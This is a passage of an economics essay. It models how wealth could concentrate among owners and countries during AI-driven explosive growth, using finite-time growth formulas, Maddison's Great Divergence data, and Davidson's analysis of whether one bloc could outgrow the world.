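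| 100-fold | 25% | 68% | 84% |
| 9,000-fold (all sunlight reaching the Earth) | 3% | 37% | 77% |
| 20 trillion-fold (the Sun's whole output) | Less than 0.0001% | 0.2% | 26% |

Consumers who save nine-tenths of their income would keep a large majority of all wealth until the economy was using all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Those who save half would lose that majority well before then. If 5 percent of tasks always need people, consumers who save half would keep 75 percent of all wealth if growth stops at 3.6-fold, and 28 percent if it stops at 72-fold. These shares don't count the wages that such an economy would still pay.

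Faster growth also reaches a ceiling sooner. Energy use would take about 96 years to grow 9,000-fold at 10 percent a year, but only 13 years if it doubled annually. The Sun's whole output would allow only 44 doublings from today's level.

Owners who consume stop losing ground once the economy reaches its ceiling only if further investment then earns nothing. Owners of land and sunlight might still earn income from them after growth had stopped. Reinvestors could use that income to buy out consumers, whose share of wealth would keep falling.

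## Increasing returns and takeover in finite time

So far, we have assumed that all owners earn the same return at any given moment, however much they own. But the returns of large American endowments and of rich Swedes suggest that bigger fortunes might earn higher percentage returns. With these *increasing returns to scale*, an owner's wealth grows at a higher rate as it gets larger. One owner can then take over completely in a finite time, and that owner may not be the one who saves the most.

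### The formula

In the simplest version, each doubling of wealth raises the return by the same proportion:

dW/dt = s × a × W^(1+e)

W is an owner's wealth, dW/dt is its growth in money per year, and s is the saving rate, as before. The owner's rate of return is a × W^e, where the constant a sets the general level of returns and e measures how strongly returns depend on size. If e is 0, everyone earns the same rate. An owner with twice the wealth earns twice the rate if e is 1, and 7 percent more if e is 0.1, such as 10.7 percent instead of 10 percent.

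To solve the equation, divide both sides by W^(1+e) and integrate. W^(−e) then falls by a constant amount, e × s × a, every year. If W₀ is the owner's starting wealth and r₀ its starting return,

W(t) = W₀ / (1 − e × s × r₀ × t)^(1/e)

The bracket shrinks to zero after 1/(e × s × r₀) years, at which point the formula gives infinite wealth. For an owner who reinvests everything, s is 1 and the starting growth rate is r₀, so the time is 1/(e × r₀). If r₀ is 10 percent a year, that is 10 years when e is 1 and 100 years when e is 0.1.

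When e is 1, the first doubling takes five years. The return has doubled by then, so the next doubling takes two and a half years and the one after that a year and a quarter. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into ten years. When e is 0.1, the first doubling takes 6.7 years, and each later one takes 93 percent as long as the one before.

Biologists use the same equation for molecules that copy themselves. Karev and Koonin (2013), in *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*, describe three outcomes. Constant returns lead to survival of the fittest, where the fittest is the owner who saves the largest fraction of income. Increasing returns lead to "survival of the common", which favours whoever is already large. Decreasing returns lead to "survival of everybody". If e were −0.5, a consumer who saved half of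 its income would settle at a quarter of a full reinvestor's wealth.

### A rival half as large

Suppose two owners reinvest everything and e is 1. The leader starts with 100 and earns 10 percent, so the rival, who starts with 50, earns 5 percent.

| Year | Leader's wealth | Rival's wealth | Rival's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| 5 | 200 | 67 | 25% |
| 9 | 1,000 | 91 | 8% |
| 9.9 | 10,000 | 99 | 1% |
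| 10 | Infinite | 100 | 0 |

When the leader's wealth becomes infinite in year 10, the rival's has only doubled. The rival saved just as much, and its wealth would have become infinite in year 20. Even if the rival had started with 90 percent of the leader's wealth, its wealth would have grown only tenfold by year 10, and its share would also be zero.

If returns are partly random, luck can decide who leads. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* describes a process in which balls drop one at a time into bins, and a bin's chance of getting the next ball is proportional to the pth power of the number of balls it already holds. Khanin and Khanin proved that if p is above 1, one bin eventually gets every further ball. If p is exactly 1, the shares settle at random values. Here p corresponds to 1 + e, so any positive e eventually leads to a monopoly, though this may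 take a very long time if e is small.

### What the infinity means in practice

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population since the birth of Jesus and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a day they seem to have chosen as a joke. Population growth peaked in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020. Roodman (2020) recounts this in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, then fits a related model to world output since 10,000 BCE. His median date for output reaching infinity is 2047.

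Roodman takes the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model stops being accurate at some earlier point, because new techniques take time to spread and natural resources can run short. Output could still become enormous before then, so the important question for a smaller owner is how much of its share it would lose before growth reached those limits.

With e at 1, the rival would lose nearly all of its share. Binder's fastest estimate was a continuous growth rate of 0.95 a year. In the table's example, the leader's return reaches that level after about nine years, when the rival still has 9 percent of their combined wealth. If returns can go no higher, the leader keeps growing at 0.95, while the rival's return rises only from 9 percent to about 25 percent by year 16. By then the leader's wealth has multiplied 9,000-fold, roughly the limit for an economy that captures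 all the sunlight reaching Earth, and the rival's share is 0.03 percent.

When e is 0.1, the limits arrive early enough to make a difference. After about 60 years, the leader's wealth has grown 9,000-fold and the rival still has a 16 percent share. The rival's share drops below 1 percent only once the leader's wealth has grown more than a billionfold.

### Size against thrift

An owner who consumes can win this race if it starts out large enough. The winner is whoever would reach infinity first, which means the owner with the larger s × W₀^e. To beat a full reinvestor, a consumer needs a starting fortune more than

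(1/s)^(1/e)

times as large.

| Consumer's saving rate | Lead needed if e = 1 | If e = 0.5 | If e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times | 2.9 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1,024 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times | 10 billion times |

When increasing returns are strong, a moderate lead makes up for a lot of spending. When they are weak, thrift nearly always wins.

Mariano and Fontanari (2024), in *Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Approach to the Population Dynamics of Early Replicators*, analyze the case where e is 1 for two kinds of molecule, each of which makes an enzyme that helps its own kind multiply. The kind with the larger product of starting share and efficiency takes over the population. After that, a rare newcomer can't displace it even if the newcomer is far more efficient, which is why biologists call the outcome a "once-forever" decision. Saving more is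 like being more efficient for owners, but a newcomer with very little capital could not overtake an established fortune by saving more.

The consumer from the worked example, who starts with nine times the reinvestor's wealth and saves half its income, wins if e is above about 0.32. For example, if e is 1 and the consumer initially earns a 10 percent return, the reinvestor initially earns only 1.1 percent, and in theory the consumer owns everything after 20 years.

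If e is 0.1, the consumer loses faster than it would without increasing returns. Its share falls from 90 to 10 percent in 74 years, compared with 88 years at a constant 10 percent return (both with continuous compounding). The consumer's larger size helps it at first, so the reinvestor needs 49 years to catch up instead of 44. After that, the reinvestor is larger and earns the higher return.

This protection requires the 90 percent to be a single fortune. If it were split among a million households, each would earn the return of a small owner.

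### Private and shared scale effects

In all these examples, each owner's return depends on its own wealth, so the scale effect is *private*. If the effect were *shared* instead, returns would rise with total capital in the economy, and every owner would earn the same market rate.

Technology is the main reason to expect a shared effect. In Roodman's example, an economy doubles its workers, machines and skills over a generation, which doubles output. If it also doubles its technology, output quadruples. It then has four times as much to reinvest, so in the next generation it can triple every input, and output rises ninefold. Growth speeds up because one person can use an idea without leaving less of it for others. If ideas spread freely, a small owner's machines improve as quickly as a large owner's. Forethought points out that even countries share much of this effect when they trade.

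When all owners share the benefit of increasing returns, a small saver is not at a disadvantage for being small. Its relative position still follows the earlier formula, G^(s−1), so its loss depends only on how much it saves and on total growth.

Accelerating growth can raise or lower a rich consumer's share of wealth, depending on whether the effect is private or shared. Suppose again that the consumer starts with 90 percent of the wealth, with e at 1 and a starting return of 10 percent. If the effect is private, the consumer owns nearly everything after 20 years. If it is shared, the reinvestor also earns 10 percent from the start, and the consumer's share falls to 10 percent in less than 17 years. Capping the return at Binder's 0.95 lengthens that to about 21 years, still far less than the 88 years at a constant return.

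### Does a larger fortune cause higher returns?

*Wealth, Returns, and Taxation* (Gaillard and Wangner, 2021) separates two reasons why rich people might earn higher returns. The first is scale dependence, in which wealth itself brings better returns. The second is type dependence, in which people with skill or a taste for risk earn better returns and become rich as a result. Gaillard and Wangner found that models with only one of the two reproduced the American distributions of wealth and returns almost as well as a model with both. Fagereng and colleagues think both are at work in Norway. If all investors used equally good AIs, differences in skill would disappear, but larger fortunes would keep any advantage that comes from their size.

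This advantage appears small in existing data. In Sweden, the expected return above the safe rate was about 1.75 times as high for the top 0.01 percent as for the middle. If the top group held a thousand times as much wealth per household, and that explained the whole difference in returns, e would be about 0.08. At that value, a consumer who saves half would need about 5,200 times a reinvestor's wealth to beat them. Even 0.08 is probably too high, since the Swedish researchers attribute the difference to risk.

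The gap in returns between the rich and everyone else hasn't been stable either. In *Scale-Dependent Returns and the Interest Rate*, Hayati (2025) used American household surveys from 1949 to 2022 and found that the wealthiest tenth earned annual returns 1.4 percentage points lower than everyone else's before 1980 and 1.7 points higher after it. Hayati attributes the reversal to interest rates, which generally rose until about 1980 and fell afterwards. The rich own more shares and private businesses, whose prices fall when rates rise. Over the whole period, returns rose with wealth across the bottom 90 percent and were roughly flat within the top tenth.

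The surveys don't record each household's capital gains, so Hayati used the average gain for each type of asset. This would miss owners who picked better shares than others, although a check that allowed for this strengthened the result. If explosive growth pushed up interest rates, as Chow and colleagues expect, large fortunes might even earn less than small ones for a while.

### Advice, private companies and market power

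Investment advice is the clearest case of a private advantage because, as Best and Dogra point out, the same plan works for a larger sum. AI wouldn't change this. Trammell expects everyone with the same budget to get equally good advice, but larger owners can spend more on it, and the cost of good advice may grow more slowly than the fortune being invested.

But spreading costs like these over a larger fortune can't keep raising returns for ever. Suppose that $1 million a year spent on AI research adds 5 percentage points to an owner's return. After paying for the research, an owner with $20 million gains nothing, an owner with $1 billion gains 4.9 points, and an owner with $100 billion gains 4.999 points. Growing beyond $1 billion therefore adds less than 0.1 points. In Best and Dogra's main model, returns also stop rising once an owner is rich enough to manage capital full time.

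Private data could also give an established investor an advantage. Trammell imagines an automated trading firm that gets more out of the same AI than a newcomer would, because of what the firm has learned over the years. He expects this advantage to fade as old knowledge becomes less relevant.

Access to private companies may matter more. Between 1979 and 2015, the share of American wealth held by the top 1 percent rose from 23 to 36 percent, while private firms' share of the value created by corporate patents, net of research costs, rose from 16.5 to 39 percent. In *Private Innovation and Wealth Inequality*, Ebrahimian and Ljungqvist (2026) built a model in which only the top 1 percent can invest in innovative private firms. It reproduces about 9 points of the 13-point rise in the top 1 percent's wealth share. If everyone earns the same return, the model produces a rise of less than one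 point.

The model assumes that access is unequal without testing this, and the patent values for private firms are estimates based on those of listed firms. The advantage is also modest. Innovation adds about 2 percent a year to total wealth in the data. If private firms produce 39 percent of this and it all goes to people who own 36 percent of the wealth, those people earn about 2 points a year more than everyone else. At an ordinary return of 5 percent, and if everyone reinvested everything, that gap would take more than two centuries to reduce the others' share of wealth from 90 to 10 percent. Because the advantage begins at a threshold, someone far above it earns no higher a return than someone just past it.

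Trammell expects private markets to keep growing. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent now. More and more of a firm's value lies in technology that outsiders can't easily assess and that the firm wants to keep secret. This favours investors large enough to investigate the technology themselves. If wealth became very concentrated, firms would also have less reason to go public, since the public would have little money to invest.

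Market power could raise a large owner's return without making its capital more productive. Gaillard and Wangner allow for this in their model, where part of a high return can be money extracted from other people. But these gains are limited by how much income is left to take from others. If capital earns 10 percent overall, an owner with a tenth of it could in principle earn 100 percent by taking everyone else's income, while an owner with nine-tenths could earn at most 11.1 percent. Market power might therefore speed up the early part of a takeover, but it couldn't keep returns rising afterwards.

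The LessWrong post *If all invested dollars are managed by agents* argues for much stronger effects. According to the post, human companies become sloppy when they grow too large, but AI can copy itself instead of spreading its attention thinly. The leading chipmakers would have the capital, experience and supply chains to keep newcomers out, and the fastest-growing conglomerate would eventually absorb the others. This is speculation, but automation might well remove the limit that sloppiness places on company size.

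Even so, the advantage would belong to the company. According to the post, the final conglomerate would have many shareholders, some with almost no shares. If a person with one share earns the same percentage return as a person with a billion, increasing returns inside the company benefit all its owners in proportion to their shares.

### Why owners would pool their capital

If size did raise returns, small owners would have a strong reason to pool their capital. With e at 0.1, a million equal owners who did so would earn four times the return that each could earn alone. Investment funds already offer part of this benefit, and fees on American share funds fell from over 2 percent of assets in 1980 to about 1 percent in 2007.

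Best and Dogra give several reasons why investors don't simply buy one another's plans. A buyer can't easily tell careful research from careless research, and a seller can't stop the buyer from passing the plan on. Trammell thinks AI could help by making secretive companies easier to value or small savings easier to combine, but he doubts that the gap between rich and poor investors would vanish. He also suggests giving banks more freedom to invest deposits and making it easier for fast-growing firms to go public.

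Cheaper pooling makes long-run inequality worse in Best and Dogra's model. The richest owners end up with all the capital, as the most patient household does in Becker's economy, and anyone who earns even slightly less than they do ends up living on wages. When pooling becomes cheaper, managing capital full time is worthwhile only for people with larger fortunes, so fewer and richer owners remain. But this result depends on falling returns. In a fully automated economy, the wealth of someone who earned slightly less than the richest could keep growing, and cheaper pooling would narrow the gap between them.

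If the argument for pooling is taken to its conclusion, a few managers should run all the capital. In Best and Dogra's model, small owners waste effort by each doing research that one person could do for everybody. A planner maximizing total welfare would have a tiny minority manage the capital and give most of the income to everyone else, much as Alaska's state oil fund pays residents a dividend. Trammell argues that if pooling cost nothing, people would voluntarily exchange their capital for a proportional share of the profits. Where large investments earn more, capital divided among many separate owners earns less in total, and a common fund could avoid this loss by keeping the capital together and dividing only the income.

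Members of such a fund would all earn the same percentage return, so nobody would lose ground for being small, but those who spent more would still lose ground to those who spent less. A very rich consumer could be worse off than before, because it would lose the size advantage that had been making up for its spending.

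## The Great Divergence as a precedent

China's share of world output fell from about a third in 1820 to less than a twentieth in 1950, while the American share rose from 2 to 27 percent. These changes were part of what historians call the Great Divergence, when Western Europe and North America pulled away from the rest of the world. Small differences in growth rates produced these large shifts in share.

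The British economist Angus Maddison, in *Shares of the Rich and the Rest in the World Economy*, traced incomes back to the year 1000. The table gives his estimates of shares of world output, then of yearly income per person in 1990 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries.

| | 1820 | 1870 | 1913 | 1950 | 1973 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 23%, $1,202 | 33%, $1,960 | 33%, $3,457 | 26%, $4,578 | 26%, $11,417 | 19%, $19,912 |
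| United States | 2%, $1,257 | 9%, $2,445 | 19%, $5,301 | 27%, $9,561 | 22%, $16,689 | 21%, $29,037 |
| China | 33%, $600 | 17%, $530 | 9%, $552 | 5%, $448 | 5%, $838 | 15%, $4,803 |
| India | 16%, $533 | 12%, $533 | 7%, $673 | 4%, $619 | 3%, $853 | 6%, $2,160 |
| Japan | 3%, $669 | 2%, $737 | 3%, $1,387 | 3%, $1,921 | 8%, $11,434 | 7%, $21,218 |

China can be treated as one owner and the rest of the world as the other. The ratio of output in the rest of the world to output in China rose about tenfold in 130 years, or 1.8 percent a year. At that rate, an owner's share would take nearly 250 years to fall from 90 to 10 percent, compared with 94 years for the consumer in the worked example.

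The gaps in growth of income per person were smaller still. Western Europe's income per person went from twice China's in 1820 to ten times China's in 1950, an average growth gap of 1.3 percent a year. Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden (2014), in *GDP per capita since 1820*, found that the richest countries were about five times as rich as the poorest in 1820 and more than thirty times as rich in 1950, which implies a growth gap of about 1.4 percent a year.

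*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) models what might happen to poor countries and starts with Mali. Britain's income per person was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. The ratio grew fivefold in some 220 years, or about 0.7 percent a year. If Britain's income per person grew 15 percent a year faster than Mali's, the ratio would grow fivefold in 11 to 12 years.

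### How far to trust the early figures

These numbers are uncertain. According to the Maddison Project, a group of scholars who continue Maddison's work, no official statistics fully cover output before 1900, or before 1950 in sub-Saharan Africa (documentation reproduced in Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*, 2024). Researchers often infer earlier incomes from wages and from how many people lived in towns. Mali has no direct estimate before 1950, so the fivefold ratio is based on West African figures and could be anywhere from four to six.

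China's early figures are also partly guesswork. In Maddison's *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003), Chinese income per person is exactly $600 in 1300, 1400, 1500 and 1820. The economic historian Paul Bairoch put China roughly level with Western Europe in 1800, and Kenneth Pomeranz, whose book *The Great Divergence* appeared in 2000, thought the two were comparable until late in the eighteenth century. Maddison replied that the share of people living in towns was about three times as high in Western Europe, and that Chinese people lived only two-thirds as long as Western Europeans. The disagreement is narrower for the lower Yangtze, China's richest region, where he estimated income at about $870 per person in 1750, against $1,080 in Western Europe.

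Newer work has changed the later Chinese figures too. When the Maddison Project switched from 1990 to 2011 price comparisons, China's official growth rates implied that incomes between 1890 and the early 1950s were too low to survive on. So the project adopted lower growth rates for the years since 1952, which raised its income estimates for the early 1950s. Its 2020 figures put British income at 3.6 times China's in 1800, 13 times in 1960 and 2.9 times in 2018.

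An error in the starting ratio doesn't change the growth gap very much, because it is spread over more than a century. If China and Western Europe were level in 1820, the gap up to 1950 averaged 1.8 percent a year instead of 1.3. The newer figures for Britain and China imply 0.8 percent.

The choice of starting date can matter more. Forethought, considering whether one country could outgrow the rest, says Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. In Maddison's data, the share rose from 2.9 percent in 1700 to 9 percent in 1870, about threefold. The rise is eightfold only if measured from 1500, long before factories.

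### Coal, wages, institutions and force

Pomeranz argued that Britain and the lower Yangtze faced the same shortage of land for food, fuel and fibre, and that Britain escaped it through luck. Britain had coal, and its colonies in the Americas supplied crops that would have taken millions of acres to grow at home. Maddison objected that Pomeranz treats trade as a windfall, even though China had turned away from foreign trade in the fifteenth century and later barred settlers from its own empty land in Manchuria.

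The economic historian Robert Allen put more weight on prices. British workers were expensive and British coal was cheap, so a machine that burned coal to save labour was profitable in Britain but would have lost money in India or China. On this account, people elsewhere could have been just as inventive but had no reason to build the machines. By the time engineers had improved them enough to be profitable in low-wage countries, Britain was far ahead.

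Maddison thought the causes went back much further. He pointed to printing, experimental science, trading towns with secure property rights and good accounting, and rival states close enough together that people and ideas could move between them. He also included conquest, slavery and the profits of Asian trade.

These explanations are more compatible than the debate over them might suggest. Cheap coal is of little use without engineers, and engineers need someone to finance their engines. It is harder to say how much coercion contributed. Western European income per person grew by more than 4 percent a year between 1950 and 1973, three times as fast as in any earlier period, while Europe was losing its empires. So colonies can't have been necessary for fast growth in economies that were already industrial, though they may have helped those economies industrialize.

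### How much came from saving

If the divergence had come from Europeans saving more, it would be a close precedent for owners who reinvest. Maddison's capital figures allow a rough test of whether it did. When a country saves more but its technology doesn't improve, its capital per unit of output rises. If capital earns a third of income, as is usually assumed, output per hour rises in proportion to the square root of that ratio.

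Britain had 68 cents of machinery and business buildings for each dollar of yearly output in 1820, and only 80 cents in 1950. That increase explains a rise in output per hour of about 8 percent, but the actual rise was more than fivefold. In the United States the ratio went from 94 cents to $2.44, which explains a rise of about 60 percent, but output per hour rose nearly tenfold.

Standard growth accounts attribute far more growth to capital. In Maddison's, British output per hour grew by 1.1 percent a year from 1820 to 1870, and increases in capital, education and other inputs account for all but 0.15 percentage points of that. The two methods are used to answer different questions. Britain had to save to pay for its new machines, but new techniques kept the return on those machines from falling. Without the techniques, further saving would soon have become unprofitable.

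In China, the same pace of investment later produced very different growth. The capital stock grew by 7.7 percent a year both from 1952 to 1978 and from 1978 to 2003, but output grew by 4.4 percent a year in the first period and 7.9 percent in the second. Maddison attributes the slower growth before 1978 to political upheaval, wasteful allocation and isolation from world trade.

### What falling behind cost

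Britain went to war with China in 1839 after Chinese officials tried to stop the opium trade. It won, took Hong Kong, and made China open five ports and pay an indemnity. Britain and France won further concessions in a second war from 1856 to 1860. The treaties of this period limited Chinese tariffs to about 5 percent, so China couldn't shelter new industries as the United States was doing.

China lost both Opium Wars even though its economy was larger than Britain's, about six times as large in 1820 and still nearly twice as large in 1870. Its falling share of world output is therefore a poor explanation for the defeats. Steamships, guns and a state that could pay for them mattered more than total output.

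In India, too, conquest came before most of the decline. The subcontinent produced more than eight times as much as Britain in 1700, and the East India Company began taking territory in 1757. Maddison thought nationalists in China, India and Indonesia were right to see colonial policy as "a major barrier" to growth. If they were right, military defeat helped cause the loss of share, and countries that lost control of their own policy fell behind faster.

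Indian income per person grew by only 0.1 percent a year between 1820 and 1950, and by 1.4 percent a year between 1950 and 1973, after independence. Yet India lost ground relative to the world average faster in the second period, because average world income grew by 2.9 percent a year, compared with 0.9 percent in the first.

China may also have become poorer in absolute terms. In Maddison's figures, its income per person fell by a quarter between 1820 and 1950, though the revisions to the Chinese data make the size of that fall doubtful.

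### How some countries caught up

Japan closed most of its income gap with the United States in a generation. Its income per person was a fifth of the American level in 1950 and more than two-thirds in 1973. The ratio of American to Japanese income shrank by about 5.5 percent a year over that period, after growing by less than 1 percent a year between 1820 and 1950. The ratio of American to Chinese income shrank by about 4 percent a year from 1973 to 2003.

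Countries behind the frontier could grow this fast because they could buy or copy machines that had taken richer countries a century to develop, and give them to workers whose previous jobs had been much less productive. Japan also had an educated workforce that it could move from war production to civilian industry. American aid and open export markets helped South Korea and Taiwan.

High saving mattered more here than it had in Britain. South Korea's capital stock grew by more than 10 percent a year for half a century. But as capital accumulated, each unit of it produced less, and by 2003 a unit produced only about a quarter as much as in 1952. Japan's growth slowed sharply once it had less left to copy, and Maddison thought the country had pushed investment to the point of diminishing returns.

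Poor countries were never guaranteed to catch up with rich ones. Trammell notes that the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest for about 75 years, but Mali is still further behind Britain than it was in 1800.

### What carries over to owners

As in the Great Divergence, a gap in growth rates between owners compounds and can overcome a large head start. China began with a third of the world economy, and a growth gap of less than 2 percent a year was enough to reduce its share to a twentieth.

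In the Great Divergence, countries grew apart mainly because some used better technology than others. Owners in the same economy can all buy the same machines, and with equally good AI managers they would earn similar returns. Their wealth would diverge because some spend more than others, and differences in spending account for little of the Great Divergence. We therefore can't use it to estimate how long a gap in saving would last.

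Population also complicates the comparison, because having more children doesn't increase an owner's fortune the way population growth increases a country's output. American output grew 116-fold between 1820 and 1950, and more than half of that growth, on a log scale, came from the population rising from 10 million to 152 million.

A country could also keep its share of world output while losing most of its share of world wealth, because foreigners can own the assets that produce the output. A foreign company's factory in Mali adds to Malian output, but its profits belong to the foreign owners. Trammell cites Piketty's estimate that foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources.

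The biggest difference is in how the loser can recover. Japan in 1950 could grow faster than the United States because it had techniques to copy and workers it could employ more productively. An owner who has fallen from 90 to 10 percent of all wealth has neither advantage. If it starts reinvesting everything, it grows as fast as the reinvestors and stays at 10 percent. It can increase its share only if the reinvestors begin to spend or if it earns a higher return than they do.

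The coercion of the Great Divergence is a relevant precedent only if property is insecure. As long as the law protects small fortunes as well as large ones, owners whose share of wealth falls lose nothing further as a result. If the largest owners could rewrite the rules, as the treaty powers did in China, losing share could make other owners lose it faster.

### Whether poor countries could catch up after AI

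The economic argument for pessimism is that automation removes the main way poor countries catch up with rich ones, because a large underused workforce stops being an advantage. Trammell, drawing on work by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, expects countries' incomes per person to stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person they started with. He makes a partial exception for countries with valuable resources, such as the Gulf states, where American firms are building data centres because of the oil.

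Latham-Proença gets a large divergence from a milder assumption, that poor countries automate the same way as rich ones, but later. In the model, machines take over the economy's tasks along an S-curve, and growth rises with the share of tasks they do. Rich countries take 15 years to automate fully and end up growing by 18 percent a year, a figure borrowed from Korinek and Suh. Poor countries follow ten years behind.

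A fixed delay leaves a follower further behind when growth is fast. When growth is 2 percent a year, the leading economy is only 22 percent larger than one following the same path ten years behind. At 18 percent a year, it is more than five times as large. In the central case, average income in the developing world after 25 years is therefore about a fifth of what it would have been with no delay. If growth at the frontier reached 30 percent a year, a ten-year delay would mean a 14-fold difference, and at 100 percent, about a thousandfold.

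Much of the delay comes from wages, for the reason Allen gave about Britain. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run. It saves money in Seattle if it replaces a worker who costs $65,000, but in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the worker costs $2,000. In the model,

delay = time for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

If machine costs halve every three years, a tenfold disadvantage means a delay of about ten years. The wage difference between Seattle and Lilongwe alone would mean a delay of fifteen years.

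Poor countries also pay higher interest rates and often lack reliable electricity. Past technologies suggest that a ten-year delay is plausible. Personal computers, mobile phones and the internet reached poor countries six to eight years after rich ones, and smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa.

AI seems to be spreading faster than that, at least as software. According to *The Next Great Divergence*, a United Nations Development Programme report, AI reached 1.2 billion users in three years, nearly 70 percent of them in developing countries. But in many low-income countries close to 5 percent of people use it, compared with two in three in some rich ones. Latham-Proença accepts that a chatbot could help a Nigerian firm without chemical engineers run a chemical plant, but the firm would still have to pay for the plant.

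Forethought is more hopeful about the spread of technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping people elsewhere build robots, unless governments stopped them. But Forethought's example is a German factory, and its argument is more encouraging for countries that already have industry than for Mali.

Rasmus Andersen, who writes on growth after AI, thinks even the delay model is too optimistic. Many poor countries never completed earlier industrial revolutions, and electricity still doesn't reach everyone. The few that caught up generally started with low-wage exports and reinvested the earnings, a route that automation might close. Latham-Proença concedes that followers might stop short of full automation or grow more slowly afterwards, either of which would widen the gap.

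If the delay stays fixed, however, the relative loss is limited, because the income ratio stops widening once both groups of countries have fully automated and grow at 18 percent a year. But an owner who keeps saving only half of their return falls further behind without limit, because their wealth always grows more slowly than that of owners who reinvest.

Whether poor countries could then close the remaining gap depends on what drives growth after the transition. If growth comes mainly from ideas, poor countries can copy them and grow faster than the leaders, as Japan did. If it comes mainly from accumulating machines, a poor country earns the same return on each machine as a rich one, so even if it reinvests all its income, it can only keep pace with others that do the same.

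## Whether one country or company could outgrow the rest

A follower can copy ideas only if they leak out of the leading country. In August 2025 Tom Davidson of Forethought asked whether a country that led in AI and kept its ideas from leaking could come to produce almost everything in the world without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to allow world domination, and Davidson wanted to know whether growth alone could create one. He set aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader, and he called his conclusions tentative.

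### Countries on the same accelerating path

He starts with countries that neither trade nor copy one another. Each of them follows

output after t years = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is the country's starting output and k is the same for everybody. This is the finite-time formula with e equal to 1, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. The largest country eventually produces more than 99 percent of the total.

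To see how fast growth would have to become, Davidson converts a lead in size into a lead in time. Suppose the leader produces 50 percent more than a rival, and both grow by 3 percent a year. The rival will need about 14 years to reach the leader's present output, so it is 14 years behind. It stays 14 years behind as both move along the same accelerating path, but 14 years' growth becomes a much larger amount. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader produces 128 times as much as the rival. In general,

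ratio of outputs = 2 raised to the power (years of lead / doubling time)

The ratio gets that large only if the fast growth lasts until the rival is growing at the same rate, which here takes another 14 years. The ratio then stays constant unless growth speeds up again. Latham-Proença's model of poor countries works the same way, with a ten-year delay in place of the 14-year lead.

### Why the leader needs more than half

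Countries do trade, and Davidson accepts that this changes the result. If countries share the benefits of size by trading, each trading bloc grows at the rate its combined output allows. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to grow without trading, the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies.

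Davidson thinks the United States might outgrow the rest of the world through its lead in AI. Its output is now a third of all other countries' combined. If that ratio rose eightfold, as he says Britain's did, the United States would produce about 70 percent of world output. The same rise would take China to two-thirds. If the ratio rose threefold, as Britain's did in Maddison's figures, the United States would produce half and China somewhat less. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce just over half.

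A bare majority would take a long time to become dominant. By his method, a bloc with 51 percent of output is only about 16 months ahead of the other 49 percent when both grow by 3 percent a year. To reach 99 percent with that lead, the bloc would need an economy that doubled every two and a half months. If output doubled every nine months, about as fast as Binder's calculation allows after construction delays, the bloc would end up with 78 percent. A bloc that started with 70 percent would be almost 29 years ahead, and could reach 99 percent with output doubling only about every four years.

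Saving matters here too, although Davidson leaves it out. If we add it to his formula, a bloc with 60 percent of output could save a smaller fraction of its income than the rest of the world and still outgrow it, as long as its saving rate was more than two-thirds of theirs.

### The price of going it alone

No country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to reproduce the work of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, before it could make such chips again. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. In that case, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards and still be on course to outgrow the others.

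The leader would also recover quickly if growth were fast enough. If its output fell to a third, recovery would take about 1.6 doublings, which is 19 months if output doubles every year and 11 days if it doubles every week. Davidson thinks a leader might well accept that loss. It could also separate its economy gradually, or use the threat of leaving to negotiate a trade deal that kept it ahead.

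His example assumes that both sides lose the same proportion. If the output of a leader with 60 percent of the world total fell to a third of its former level, while the rest of the world's fell only to half, the leader's share would drop to 50 percent. Which side would lose more depends on who makes the parts that are hardest to replace, and many of the companies that make them are outside the United States.

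### Stopping the copying

Davidson finds the objection about copying much harder to answer. The leader has to discover each technology, whereas followers can take apart the finished product. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph showing that results improved as the model did more computing. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Customers can also train their own models on a model's answers, and anyone who buys a robot can dismantle it.

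The leader's own companies would also work against the plan. When an American firm sells a new machine to a German firm, both gain. The sale also teaches people outside the United States how to build such machines, which weakens the American lead, but the seller does not bear that loss. To keep that lead, the government would have to ban many sales that make the country richer, and some of the business might then go to Chinese competitors.

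Robots could make the problem worse. Davidson expects foreign factories to build the first generation of advanced robots, which would then build the next generation nearby. He leaves open whether American companies could still earn most of the profit or gradually buy up the factories.

He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading, and he doesn't know whether any country would make one. He thinks the most likely case is a US-led group of allies extending today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. China could lead a similar group. A small faction that seized power in a coup might also try, since it could use obedient AI systems to run the government and block sales abroad.

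Members of any such coalition could later exclude one another. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of output. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and after a few more rounds only two people would be left in the bloc. Anyone who foresaw this might prefer a rule against ever excluding anyone. Davidson replies that the members may share an ideology that excludes outsiders but gives them no reason to exclude one another, that AI might help them make binding promises, and that some may take the risk. If the bloc is a single country, its government can stop regions or companies from breaking away.

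### Simulating copying against feedback

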